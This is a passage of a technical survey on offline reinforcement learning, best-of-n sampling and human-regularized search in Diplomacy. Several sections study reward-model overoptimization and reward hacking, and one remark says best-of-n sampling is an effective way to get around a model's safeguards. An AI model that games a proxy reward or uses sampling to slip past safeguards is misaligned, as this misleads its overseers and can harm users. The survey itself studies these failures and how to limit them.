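where D stands for the recorded data and μ for the actions that the learner currently favors. The last term is the usual one, which keeps each value close to the result of the Bellman update. The terms in the first bracket lower the values of actions the learner favors and raise those of actions in the recordings. An untried action gets only the reduction, so it must look very good to be chosen. With a suitable α, the method doesn't overestimate how well its policy will do on average. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, warns that a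 penalty on high values can make the estimates much too low, which is why the method also raises the recorded ones.

Implicit Q-learning, from *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), never uses the value of an untried action. It replaces the maximum in the Bellman update with a separate estimate V(s′), which it learns from recorded actions by minimizing

$$\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}[u<0]\big|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

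where $\mathbf{1}[u<0]$ is 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, V is the average value of the recorded actions, and as τ approaches 1, it approaches the value of the best one. At junction B, half the recorded turns are worth 1 and half are worth 0, so V equals τ. With τ = 0.9, the step from A to B is then worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The method gives less credit to rare actions. If only one recording in ten turned towards the goal, V at B would be 0.5.

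Finally, the method clones the recorded actions with advantage weights, but it calculates the advantages from these values instead of from what happened later in the same recording. With β = 0.1, the correct turn at B gets 22,000 times the weight of the wrong one.

### From D4RL to OGBench

In AntMaze, a group of tasks in D4RL, a simulated four-legged robot must walk through a maze and earns a reward only when it reaches the goal. The demonstrations came from programs: a planner chose a series of points along a route, and a trained walking policy moved the robot from one to the next. In the demonstrations for the medium and large mazes below, the robot walked between hand-picked places that weren't necessarily the goal of the test. A score of 100 is roughly the best possible.

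| Method | Small maze | Medium maze | Large maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 65 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 74 | 61 | 16 |

Several other methods that use the Bellman update also scored zero in the medium maze, so the update is not enough by itself.

AntMaze also turned out to be a weak test of joining routes. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, found that most of the start and goal pairs in D4RL's maze tests already occurred together in the recordings. Plain cloning may have failed simply because the recorded robots were walking to many different places and the clone was not given a specific one to aim for. But D4RL is still the default benchmark, according to *Minari* (2026), which regenerated D4RL's data because the original software is no longer maintained.

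*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) includes a stricter test. Its "stitch" recordings each cover at most four cells of a maze, so the learner must join up to eight recordings. Every method receives the goal as an input. The table gives success rates for the four-legged robot, with results from long recordings in the last column for comparison.

| Method | Medium | Large | Giant | Giant, long recordings |
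|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 45% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 29% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Hierarchical implicit Q-learning | 94% | 67% | 2% | 65% |

The hierarchical method uses its values at two levels. An upper policy picks an intermediate point, and a lower policy moves the agent there. This probably helps because neighboring positions on a long route differ little in value. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward 1,000 steps away is worth 0.00004, and one step in the right direction raises that by 1%. Errors in the network can easily hide that difference. An intermediate point 25 steps closer to the goal raises the value by 29%, which is easier to detect.

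In the large maze, the hierarchical method completed routes much longer than any in its recordings. The planner that guided the robot in those recordings could have guided it along the longer routes too if the researchers had assigned those routes, so the method outperformed the recorded demonstrations but did not exceed the planner's abilities.

Another OGBench task shows a clearer gain over the demonstrator. A simulated robot arm faces a grid of nine buttons, and pressing a button changes its color and the colors of its neighbors. The recordings come from a script that pressed buttons at random. Implicit Q-learning produced the requested color pattern 95% of the time, while cloning did so 2% of the time. With 20 buttons, implicit Q-learning succeeded only 14% of the time.

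Value-based methods don't always outperform cloning. In one task, some recordings showed the four-legged robot walking without a ball and others showed it dribbling one. Cloning was best at combining the two, with a success rate of 24%.

Researchers are still working on long routes. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) changes the Bellman update so that the learner chooses how many steps to look ahead, up to a limit, and which situation to aim for. A single update can then carry value across many steps, so errors have fewer chances to build up.

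The evidence from human demonstrations is less impressive. D4RL includes recordings of people controlling a simulated robot arm in a kitchen, where the full task is to open a microwave and a cabinet, move a kettle and switch on a light. In one of the datasets, nobody completes all four parts. Fu and colleagues say this of one dataset and *Minari* says it of another, but conservative Q-learning averaged about two of the four parts on both, while cloning averaged 1.4 on one and 1.9 on the other. In the robot-arm study by Mandlekar and colleagues, offline reinforcement learning did worse than cloning on human recordings. None of these results shows a robot outperforming its human operators by joining parts of their attempts.

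### The dispute over Decision Transformer

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method that doesn't need the Bellman update. A transformer reads each recording as a sequence of situations, actions and returns, and learns to predict the next action. The return is the total reward still to come. To use the model, developers ask for a high return, then subtract each reward from that target as the model receives it. This is a form of conditioning, like telling a language model that Stockfish is playing.

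On D4RL's simulated walking tasks, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, against 63.9 for conservative Q-learning and 46.4 for cloning. It also found the shortest paths through a small network of points after training only on random walks, which suggested that it could join routes. But Chen and colleagues found that cloning only the highest-scoring recordings often worked as well on the walking tasks, so good scores there may come from selecting good recordings rather than joining parts of them.

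Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, argued that such models can't join routes in general, even with unlimited data. The example with A and B shows why. No recording from A has a return of 1, so the data don't show what to do if developers ask for 1 there. If they ask for 0, the model walks to B and then, if the request stays at 0, to the dead end. They could raise the request to 1 at B, but a model that remembers coming from A has no successful example to follow.

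The result with random walks doesn't contradict this. A random walker at B can turn either way, no matter where it came from, so with enough walks, some go all the way from A to the goal. The model also set a new target return at each point.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the argument in a simulated space with a wall. Some recordings started at the test's starting point but missed the goal, and others started elsewhere and reached it. Decision Transformer failed completely, while a simpler return-conditioned model without memory, called RvS, did almost as well as methods that use the Bellman update. The researchers then added recordings that left the starting point in the wrong direction, and RvS failed too. RvS had apparently succeeded before only because the usual first move happened to be right.

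They also identified two weaknesses unrelated to joining routes. First, the model can favor an action that earned a high return only by luck. Suppose one action always earns 0.99, and another earns 1 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing. A model asked for a return of 1 always chooses the second, because only that action has ever earned 1. Second, whole recordings with high returns may be extremely rare. In one of their examples, the number of recordings needed grows as $10^{H/2}$ for a task of H steps, which is ten billion for 20 steps. The Bellman update needs only enough recordings to cover each useful step.

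Ghugare and colleagues provided further evidence with new maze data in which each demonstrator stayed in one region. The tests required routes between regions, and Decision Transformer and RvS both did poorly. Ten times as much data barely helped Decision Transformer, and adding layers to its network made no difference. More recordings of the same kind still contain no trips between regions, just as more copies of isolated facts don't show a language model how to combine them.

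As a partial remedy, the researchers sometimes relabeled a recording that ended near B as the beginning of a trip to the goal, if another recording passed B on its way there. This raised success on unseen combinations by a factor of up to 2.5. But the relabeling does some of the joining before training starts, and it requires a way to tell which situations are close together.

Later work has mostly accepted the criticism. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls trouble joining routes Decision Transformer's central limitation. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) tries to fix this by training such models to maximize a learned value. In an AntMaze example from *QHyer* (2026), a sequence model from 2025 stopped halfway, in a corridor, while implicit Q-learning reached the goal.

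Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, questioned whether the Bellman update is what joins routes. They compared it with Monte Carlo methods, which learn values only from what later happened in the same attempt. A simulated agent practiced moving boxes between neighboring quarters of a grid and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With one box, a method that used the Bellman update succeeded almost every time and the Monte Carlo methods did much worse, but with four boxes even the Bellman method's success rate fell to 0%.

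In a second test, one of three boxes was always in place during training, and the agent then had to move all three. Most of the Monte Carlo methods now did well. Larger networks reduced the gap between training and test performance for both kinds of method. This may be because a network treats similar situations alike, so what it learns from one attempt also changes its estimates for others. The researchers didn't test Decision Transformer, and their agents collected new data as they learned, unlike an offline learner, so these results don't show that Decision Transformer would do as well.

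### Learning from experts

Joining routes can help even when every demonstrator is an expert. Park and colleagues give the example of recordings that each show a robot moving one object. A learner can join two of these recordings to move both objects, which no demonstrator did.

In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) showed that offline reinforcement learning can also beat cloning at the demonstrators' own task, even when all the data come from an expert. They also found that a policy trained by offline reinforcement learning on sufficiently noisy, mediocre data can outperform a clone of an expert, especially in long tasks. In their tests on simulated robots, mazes and Atari games, rare rewards and noisy data favored reinforcement learning.

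One likely reason is that an expert's recordings rarely show how to recover from a mistake, while noisy data include many situations off the best route, with rewards that indicate which actions lead back.

This advantage depends on having enough varied data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared Decision Transformer with methods based on the Bellman update on the task of twirling a pen with a simulated hand. Decision Transformer did better when there were only 25 human recordings, but the Bellman methods recovered when there were 5,000 recordings from a trained program. Developers may therefore do better to imitate demonstrations when they have a few good ones, and to estimate values when they have many of uneven quality.

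### Familiar steps and unfamiliar routes

Offline reinforcement learning can produce a better route than any in the recordings, but only as good as the best one the learner can assemble from recorded steps. If nobody ever walked down a corridor, the learner has no reliable way to tell that it is a shortcut.

The bound on rare behavior is much weaker for whole routes than for single steps. In the example, no demonstrator ever walked from A to the goal, but a clone without memory does so half the time. Offline reinforcement learning raises this to nearly 100%, a density ratio of only about 2 relative to that clone, though such ratios multiply over longer routes. A clone that remembers its whole route and copies the demonstrators exactly never walks from A to the goal, so the ratio relative to that clone is infinite.

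Even single steps may be less typical of the demonstrators than they seem. Implicit Q-learning restricts the policy to recorded actions, but its weights can make a rare action common. With the weights used above, the policy would take a turn about 2% of the time if demonstrators took it once in a million times and it were worth 1 more than the alternative. Conservative Q-learning discourages untried actions but doesn't rule them out.

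A series of familiar steps can also lead to a situation that nobody has faced. In the box-moving test, the agent sometimes carried one box to the final quarter too early, creating an arrangement that never occurred in training. Bortkiewicz and colleagues point out that recorded paths almost never meet exactly in realistic tasks, so a learner has to treat similar situations as the same. This is dangerous if the learner ignores a difference that matters. Suppose one operator half-fills a bucket with bleach, and another tops up a half-full bucket with an ammonia cleaner. If a robot is rewarded for full buckets and the two liquids look the same on its cameras, it may join the two recordings and produce a toxic gas, although each operator worked safely.

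## Choosing the best of many samples from a language model

A language model can give a different answer each time it is asked the same question. Even if most of the answers are wrong, one good answer is enough, provided a person or program can identify it. Best-of-n sampling, also called reranking, draws n outputs from a model, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. It doesn't train the model further, so it can only return an output that the model has already produced.

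### From AlphaCode to Large Language Monkeys

AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, used this idea on a very large scale. Contestants receive a written problem with a few example tests, and the contest's server runs their programs on hidden tests. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained networks of up to 41 billion parameters to predict public code and then contestants' programs. Some of those programs were wrong, so they labeled each one as correct or incorrect, and AlphaCode always gave its network the "correct" label when generating new programs.

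AlphaCode sampled up to a million programs per problem and ran them on the example tests, which eliminated about 99% of them but could still leave thousands. A second network generated more test inputs, and AlphaCode grouped the programs that gave the same outputs on them. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, up to ten in all. This kind of majority vote works because correct programs tend to behave alike, while incorrect ones can be wrong in many different ways.

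The best version of AlphaCode solved 21% of the problems in a validation set with 1,000 samples per problem, and 34% with a million. In ten contests with more than 5,000 participants each, AlphaCode finished slightly below the middle on average, and its estimated rating was higher than that of 72% of recently active users.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) studied repeated sampling more systematically. The table shows the share of problems that at least one sample solved.

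| Model | Task | One sample | Many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | Resolving real software issues | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |
| Gemma-2B | Programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 samples) |
| Pythia-160M | Mathematics problems | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 samples) |

At the time, the best single-attempt system solved 43% of the software issues, using two stronger models. Sampling could also be cheaper than using a better model. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek's model solved 30% of the issues for $11 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 27% for $51. These results compare models with each other, not with people, and the test set already includes a working solution to every issue.

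Best-of-n is still common. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers of frontier models use such methods throughout the later stages of training. For example, Meta trained Llama 2 further on outputs chosen this way.

### How pass@k works

The percentages in the table are pass@k scores, where k is the number of samples. If each sample independently has a probability p of solving a problem, the probability that at least one of k samples solves it is

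$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each sample independently has a 1% chance of success, ten samples give a 9.6% chance of at least one success, 100 give 63%, and 300 give 95%. A hundred samples contain one success on average, but some batches of 100 contain several and 37% contain none.

Researchers don't know p, so they draw N samples, count the C correct ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of k samples includes a correct one:

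$$1-\frac{\binom{N-C}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

Suppose two out of ten samples for a problem are correct. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten, and 56 of them miss both correct samples, so the estimate of pass@3 is 64/120, or 53%. The pass@k score is the average of these estimates over all problems.

The score usually rises much more slowly for a set of problems than for a single one. A few hundred samples will probably solve a problem with p = 1%, but a problem with p = 0.01% takes tens of thousands. In many of the tests by Brown and colleagues, each tenfold increase in samples added roughly the same number of percentage points to the score. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple guarantee for a perfect scorer. If a model needs C samples on average across the problems to produce a best answer, then all n samples miss in at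 most a fraction C/n of cases. With C = 50 and n = 1,000, this is 5%.

A model can get a high pass@k partly through luck. If the answer to a problem is a whole number below 1,000, random guessing will almost certainly hit it within 10,000 attempts. The mathematics test counts only the final answer, so luck may explain part of Pythia's 57%. The Pythia models solved no contest programming problems in 10,000 attempts. Luck seems less important for stronger models. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 of Llama-3-8B's correct answers to school mathematics problems and found it valid in more than 90% of cases.

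### Recognizing a correct answer

Generating 100 answers, one of them correct, is of little use without a way to tell which one is correct. The best tool for this is a verifier such as a proof checker, which can find a single valid proof among thousands of failed attempts. Where no verifier exists, developers can take a majority vote among the answers or use a reward model, a network that learns to score answers, usually from people's choices between pairs of them.

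In a test on mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues found that majority voting and a reward model often failed to pick out correct answers that Llama-3-8B had produced. At least one of 100 samples was correct for 82.9% of the problems, and at least one of 10,000 for 98.4%. They tried selecting answers with a majority vote, a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. The method that gained most from the extra samples solved 40.5% of the problems with 100 samples and only 41.4% with 10,000.

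As with rare chess moves, a vote usually discards an answer that appears in only a small share of the samples, however many samples there are. A reward model could in principle pick out a rare correct answer, but with more samples it also has more chances to give a wrong answer a high score.

Even automatic tests can be unreliable. Brown and colleagues found that for 11.3% of the software issues, running the tests twice on the same solution could give different results. Li and colleagues report that in earlier collections of contest problems, 30% to 60% of the programs that passed every test were wrong. They reduced this share to 4% in their own collection, partly by adding tests.

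Drawing more samples doesn't make up for a weak test. Suppose 0.1% of a model's programs are correct, and another 1% are wrong but still pass the test. Then only one in 11 passing programs is correct. With enough samples, some program will almost certainly pass, but it is no more likely to be correct.

### How far selection can move a policy

Selection can't return an output that the policy never sampled. If the original policy $\pi_0$ gives an output y with probability $\pi_0(y)$, the probability that best-of-n returns it is therefore at most the probability that it appears among the n samples:

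$$\pi_n(y) \;\le\; 1-\big(1-\pi_0(y)\big)^n \;\le\; n\,\pi_0(y)$$

The density ratio is therefore at most n. The proof does not depend on how outputs are scored, so the bound holds even if the scorer prefers harmful outputs. It also applies to whole categories of outputs, such as all answers that contain an insult. The bound for filtered demonstrations has the same form, with 1/q in place of n.

The middle expression is the pass@k formula again. If a good verifier has a 63% chance of finding a rare solution in a given number of samples, a bad scorer has the same chance of finding an equally rare harmful output in that many samples.

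The KL divergence has a bound too. Replace each output's score with its percentile u, the share of the policy's outputs that score lower. For an ordinary sample, u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of n percentiles is below u only if all n are, which has probability $u^n$, so the density of the highest one is $n u^{n-1}$. For ordinary samples the density is 1 everywhere, which makes $n u^{n-1}$ the density ratio as well. Averaging its logarithm over the selected outputs gives

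$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\,\ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last two columns of the table show how common a behavior could become if the scorer always preferred it.

| n | KL bound | Behavior with probability 1 in 1,000 | Behavior with probability 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 nats | 1% | 1 in 100 million |
| 100 | 3.6 nats | 10% | 1 in 10 million |
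| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 63% | 1 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 nats | practically 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

Many papers treated the KL formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. The derivation assumes that each output takes up a negligible range of percentiles, which is false when the policy often gives the same output. In the paper's simplest example, a policy gives one of two answers with equal probability. Drawing more samples can at most double the better answer's probability, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

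The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1. For n = 1,000, the error is at most 0.002 nats if no output has a probability above one in a billion. Long texts often meet this condition, but short answers may not. The formula overstates the divergence most when the highest-scoring answer is already common, because selection then changes the distribution of outputs very little.

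### Over-optimizing a proxy reward

If the scorer is only a proxy for what people want, choosing from more samples can eventually make the answers worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect with answers from language models that had learned from human demonstrations. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores, called the gold reward, as the true quality. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its preferences between pairs of answers. They then used best-of-n to pick the answer that a proxy scored highest, and checked that answer's gold reward.

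As n grew, the gold reward first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain over a single sample followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

α measures how much selection helps at first, and β how quickly over-optimization cancels that benefit. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, or about 150 samples. With 60,000 samples it falls to 0.66, even though the proxy's score keeps rising. The researchers chose the form of the curve using data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold rewards.

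One reason for the gap between proxy and gold reward is that picking the highest-scoring answer favors answers the proxy overrates. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same spread. An answer that scores four points above average will then, on average, be only two points above average in true quality. But true quality still rises with the score, so errors of this kind can't explain why true quality falls.

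Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may learn to always score longer answers higher. The longest of ten samples may well be the most informative, but the longest of 10,000 may just ramble. People's judgments may also differ from what they really want, a problem the experiment leaves out.

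For questions with a right answer, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe selection as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of score are normally distributed, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$ for correct and wrong answers. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls towards zero. The best wrong answer catches up at roughly

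$$n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, this happens at about 260 samples. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.1 instead, it takes more than 10²¹ samples, far more than anyone could draw. A scorer's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many samples it can handle, which depends on the scores it gives to the few wrong answers it rates highest.

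More human feedback helps, but with diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 samples per question. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold reward that selection could reach grew in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where M is the number of comparisons, which increases by only 40% over that range. Their theory suggests that the KL divergence should grow no faster than about ln M, because beyond that point the proxy has too little information to justify more selection.

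### Selecting more cautiously

Choosing the best of n samples can make an output at most n times as common, which limits how quickly a proxy's errors can grow. If the proxy's mean squared error on the policy's ordinary outputs is ε², its mean squared error on the selected outputs is at most nε², and its average error is at most ε√n. If ε is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average error could reach 0.2 with 16 samples and 0.5 with 100. Huang, Block and colleagues proved that in the worst case, the loss in true quality grows at about this rate.

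They blame this on n having two roles. A larger n makes it more likely that a good answer is among the samples, but it also lets selection move the policy further. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates these roles. It gives no weight to outputs that score below a threshold and weights the rest in proportion to how far they exceed it. A parameter β limits the density ratio, however many samples one draws. For scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is about 10.

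The researchers tested this on school mathematics problems with a small language model and a budget of 8,192 samples. With the weakest of four reward models, ordinary best-of-n reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single sample, while the new method changed it little at its best setting of β. With the two best reward models, both methods raised accuracy by 12% to 13%. The new method therefore helps more when the reward model is poor.

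*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes choosing among the samples at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$, where r is the score. With λ = 1 and three samples that score 3, 2 and 1, the method picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. As λ approaches zero, it becomes ordinary best-of-n, and for very large λ it becomes a single random sample. Adjusting λ gives finer control than changing n, and the factor-n bound still holds. But the method still relies on the proxy's scores, so it reduces but doesn't eliminate the effect of misleading scores.

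In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead penalize unusual answers. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. When the network's prediction for a new answer is far off, that answer is probably unlike those the reward model scores reliably, so the method lowers its score. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n peaked at 79.3% and dropped to 71.5% at 512 samples. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512. On a harder set of reasoning problems, ordinary best-of-n fell from 17.3% to 1.7%, while ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer gave 22.1%.

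Similar problems affect robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested best-of-n on policies that control robots from camera images and written instructions. With a perfect verifier, the robot completed more tasks safely as the number of samples increased. When the researchers added errors to the verifier, more samples could cancel the gains and cause more safety violations. Soft best-of-n helped with some kinds of error but not with others.

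### How much the bound guarantees

For moderate n, best-of-n has the clearest guarantee of any method for improving on an imitation policy. The 1/q bound for filtered demonstrations holds only if a new policy copies the filtered data exactly, but best-of-n uses samples from the original policy. Its bound depends only on n, so nobody has to trust the scorer or inspect the network to rely on it.

The guarantee weakens in proportion to n, which matters for a system with many users. If a model answers a million questions a day, an output with a probability of one in a billion appears about once in three years. With n = 1,000 and a scorer that ranks it highest, it could appear once a day. Attackers can exploit this too, and they choose n themselves. Beirami and colleagues note that best-of-n is an effective way to get around a model's safeguards.

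The bound is also relative to the model, not to the people it imitates. If an imperfect copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something people would never do, choosing the best of 1,000 samples can raise that chance to 63%.

Systems that act need more care than systems that only write. In the tests on software issues, each of the 250 samples was a complete attempt with many steps, so selection could make a harmful series of steps at most 250 times as likely. If the system had chosen the best of 250 options at every step, this limit would have grown by a factor of 250 with each step. Rejected attempts also matter if they run outside a sandbox, because a deleted file stays deleted even if the system selects another attempt. The chance that at least one of n attempts does harm is at most n times the chance for a single attempt.

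None of this limits how good the selected output can be. If a model finds a valid proof of some theorem once in 1,000 attempts, a proof checker will find one among 5,000 samples 99% of the time, even if no person has ever proved the theorem. But if the model finds one only once in a billion attempts, all 5,000 samples will almost certainly fail, and a better checker won't help.

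## Diplomacy and chess programs that search while staying close to human play

Best-of-n scores answers after the model has finished writing them. A game-playing program can judge a move before playing it, because the rules determine what position the move leads to. Looking ahead in this way is called search. It needs a policy, which proposes moves worth considering, and a value estimate, which predicts how well a player will do from a given position. Both can come from records of human games, by training one network to predict people's moves and another to predict who went on to win.

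Search can make an imitation policy much stronger, but it can also lead to moves that people would not play. Researchers at Meta studied how to control this in the board game Diplomacy, where a program needs people's cooperation and does badly if it ignores human habits.

### Why self-play fails in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe, and whoever controls 18 wins. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move, or support another unit, including another player's. Players can rarely win without such help, so they normally negotiate before each turn. In the "no-press" version they can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves. If nobody wins, a common scoring system divides the points in proportion to the square of each player's number of centers. Three survivors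 with 17, 10 and 7 centers would get 66%, 23% and 11%. The average score is one-seventh, or 14.3%.

Programs have mastered chess and Go by playing against themselves, without any human games. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, enough self-play can in principle find a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Self-play has no such guarantee in Diplomacy, because good play depends on what the other players expect. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow the drivers' existing conventions rather than its own solution.

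*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) tested DORA, a program that learned entirely from self-play. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the seven-player game, a single DORA did no better than average against six programs trained on human data. When a single program trained on human data played against six DORAs, it lost badly. Self-play had apparently produced workable conventions that differed from those of human players.

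### The piKL rule

Jacob and colleagues introduced a search method called piKL that rewards an action's value but charges for moving away from human play. It looks for the policy π that maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$$

where Q(a) is the estimated value of action a, τ is the imitation policy, and λ is the price of each nat of KL divergence. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one action to another gains nothing. This means that Q(a) − λ ln(π(a)/τ(a)) must be the same for every action, which gives

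$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

An action's probability is therefore its human probability times a factor that grows with its value. Suppose people play a move 1% of the time, and it is worth 1 more than any alternative. With λ = 1, its weight is 0.01 × 2.72 = 0.027, against 0.99 for all other moves combined, so the program plays it 2.7% of the time. With λ = 0.2, the factor is e⁵, or 148, and the program plays it 60% of the time. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for a move that people play once in a billion times.

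| λ | Move that people play 1% of the time | Move that people play once in a billion times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 1 in 370 million |
| 0.2 | 60% | 1 in 7 million |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 1 in 45,000 |
| 0.04 | practically 100% | 99% |

In Diplomacy, an action is a complete set of orders for all of a player's units. Each unit has 26 valid orders on average, so a player with five units has about 12 million possible actions. The program therefore samples up to 30 likely actions per player from the imitation policy and considers only those. How good each action is depends on what the other six players do at the same time. The program starts with a guess at everyone's policy, draws an action for each player, and updates its estimate of how well each candidate action does against the other players' draws. It then recalculates the policies with the rule above and repeats. Over many rounds, the average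 policies settle to a point where no player expects to gain by changing, once the penalty is included.

Jacob and colleagues tested how well different versions of the program predicted human orders in 226 games, and how well each scored against six copies of the imitation policy. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, the program predicted human orders as accurately as the imitation policy did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored higher but predicted human orders less accurately. This version still scored about 5% more than search with no penalty, and was about 6% better at predicting human orders. A slight pull towards human play made the program stronger, probably because its opponents played like people.

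The method also works in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) models partners of different skill by giving them different values of λ. It always measures the penalty against the same imitation policy, so that the program does not drift from human conventions over repeated rounds of training.

### Diplodocus and Cicero against people

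*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) combines piKL with self-play to train a program called Diplodocus. During search, the program models each player with a λ between 0.0001 and 0.1, so other players may stick closely to human habits or depart from them when that is to their advantage. It then chooses its own action with λ = 0.0001, which gives it more freedom to depart from human play than it generally expects of others. On the first turn it uses 0.01 instead, to vary its openings as people do.

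The researchers organized a tournament of 200 no-press games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and the people didn't know which player was the program. Two versions of Diplodocus, trained with different values of λ, took part. The table ranks by Elo rating the 43 participants who played at least five games. The rating also accounts for the strength of their opponents and their starting positions.

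| Participant | Rank | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% | 50 |
| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 25% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% | 50 |

BRBot learned the best response to the imitation policy, so it predicts that people will play exactly as that policy does, blunders included. Bakhtin and colleagues think Diplodocus does better because it predicts fewer serious mistakes. The tournament shows that Diplodocus plays at least at the level of the experts who took part. It does not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even than BRBot, because the standard errors are about four percentage points for the programs and six for the highest-ranked person. Three expert players also judged the games without knowing which program was which. Each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, and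 each picked one as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

As training progressed, DORA and a similar program that started from human imitation became worse at predicting human orders. Diplodocus-High became much stronger while still predicting them accurately. But this test measured the network that proposes actions, before search with λ = 0.0001 chose among them, so the orders Diplodocus played may have been less human.

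Meta's next program, Cicero, played the full game with negotiation. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) describes how it combines a language model with piKL. The imitation policy takes the conversation into account, so a promise changes what Cicero expects. In one position, Cicero offered England a truce. When England agreed to withdraw a fleet, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that it would. When England replied with hostility instead, Cicero predicted about a 90% chance of an attack. Cicero also turned down one deal because the moves England asked for would have left Cicero too exposed.

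Cicero first decided which actions it intended to play and which it expected from its partner, then wrote messages to fit them. Experts judged 93% of its messages consistent with its plans, compared with 76% for a language model that was given neither the plans nor the state of the board. Filters then removed messages that made no sense or revealed too much.

In 2022 Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league, against 82 people who didn't know that one of the players was an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, more than twice its opponents' average of 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. Nobody wrote during a game that they suspected a machine, though one player voiced a suspicion afterwards. Players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn, which may have made odd messages easier to excuse.

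In both programs, human games supplied the conventions, while search and self-play supplied better judgment about which actions lead to good positions.

### Matching human moves at a chosen rating

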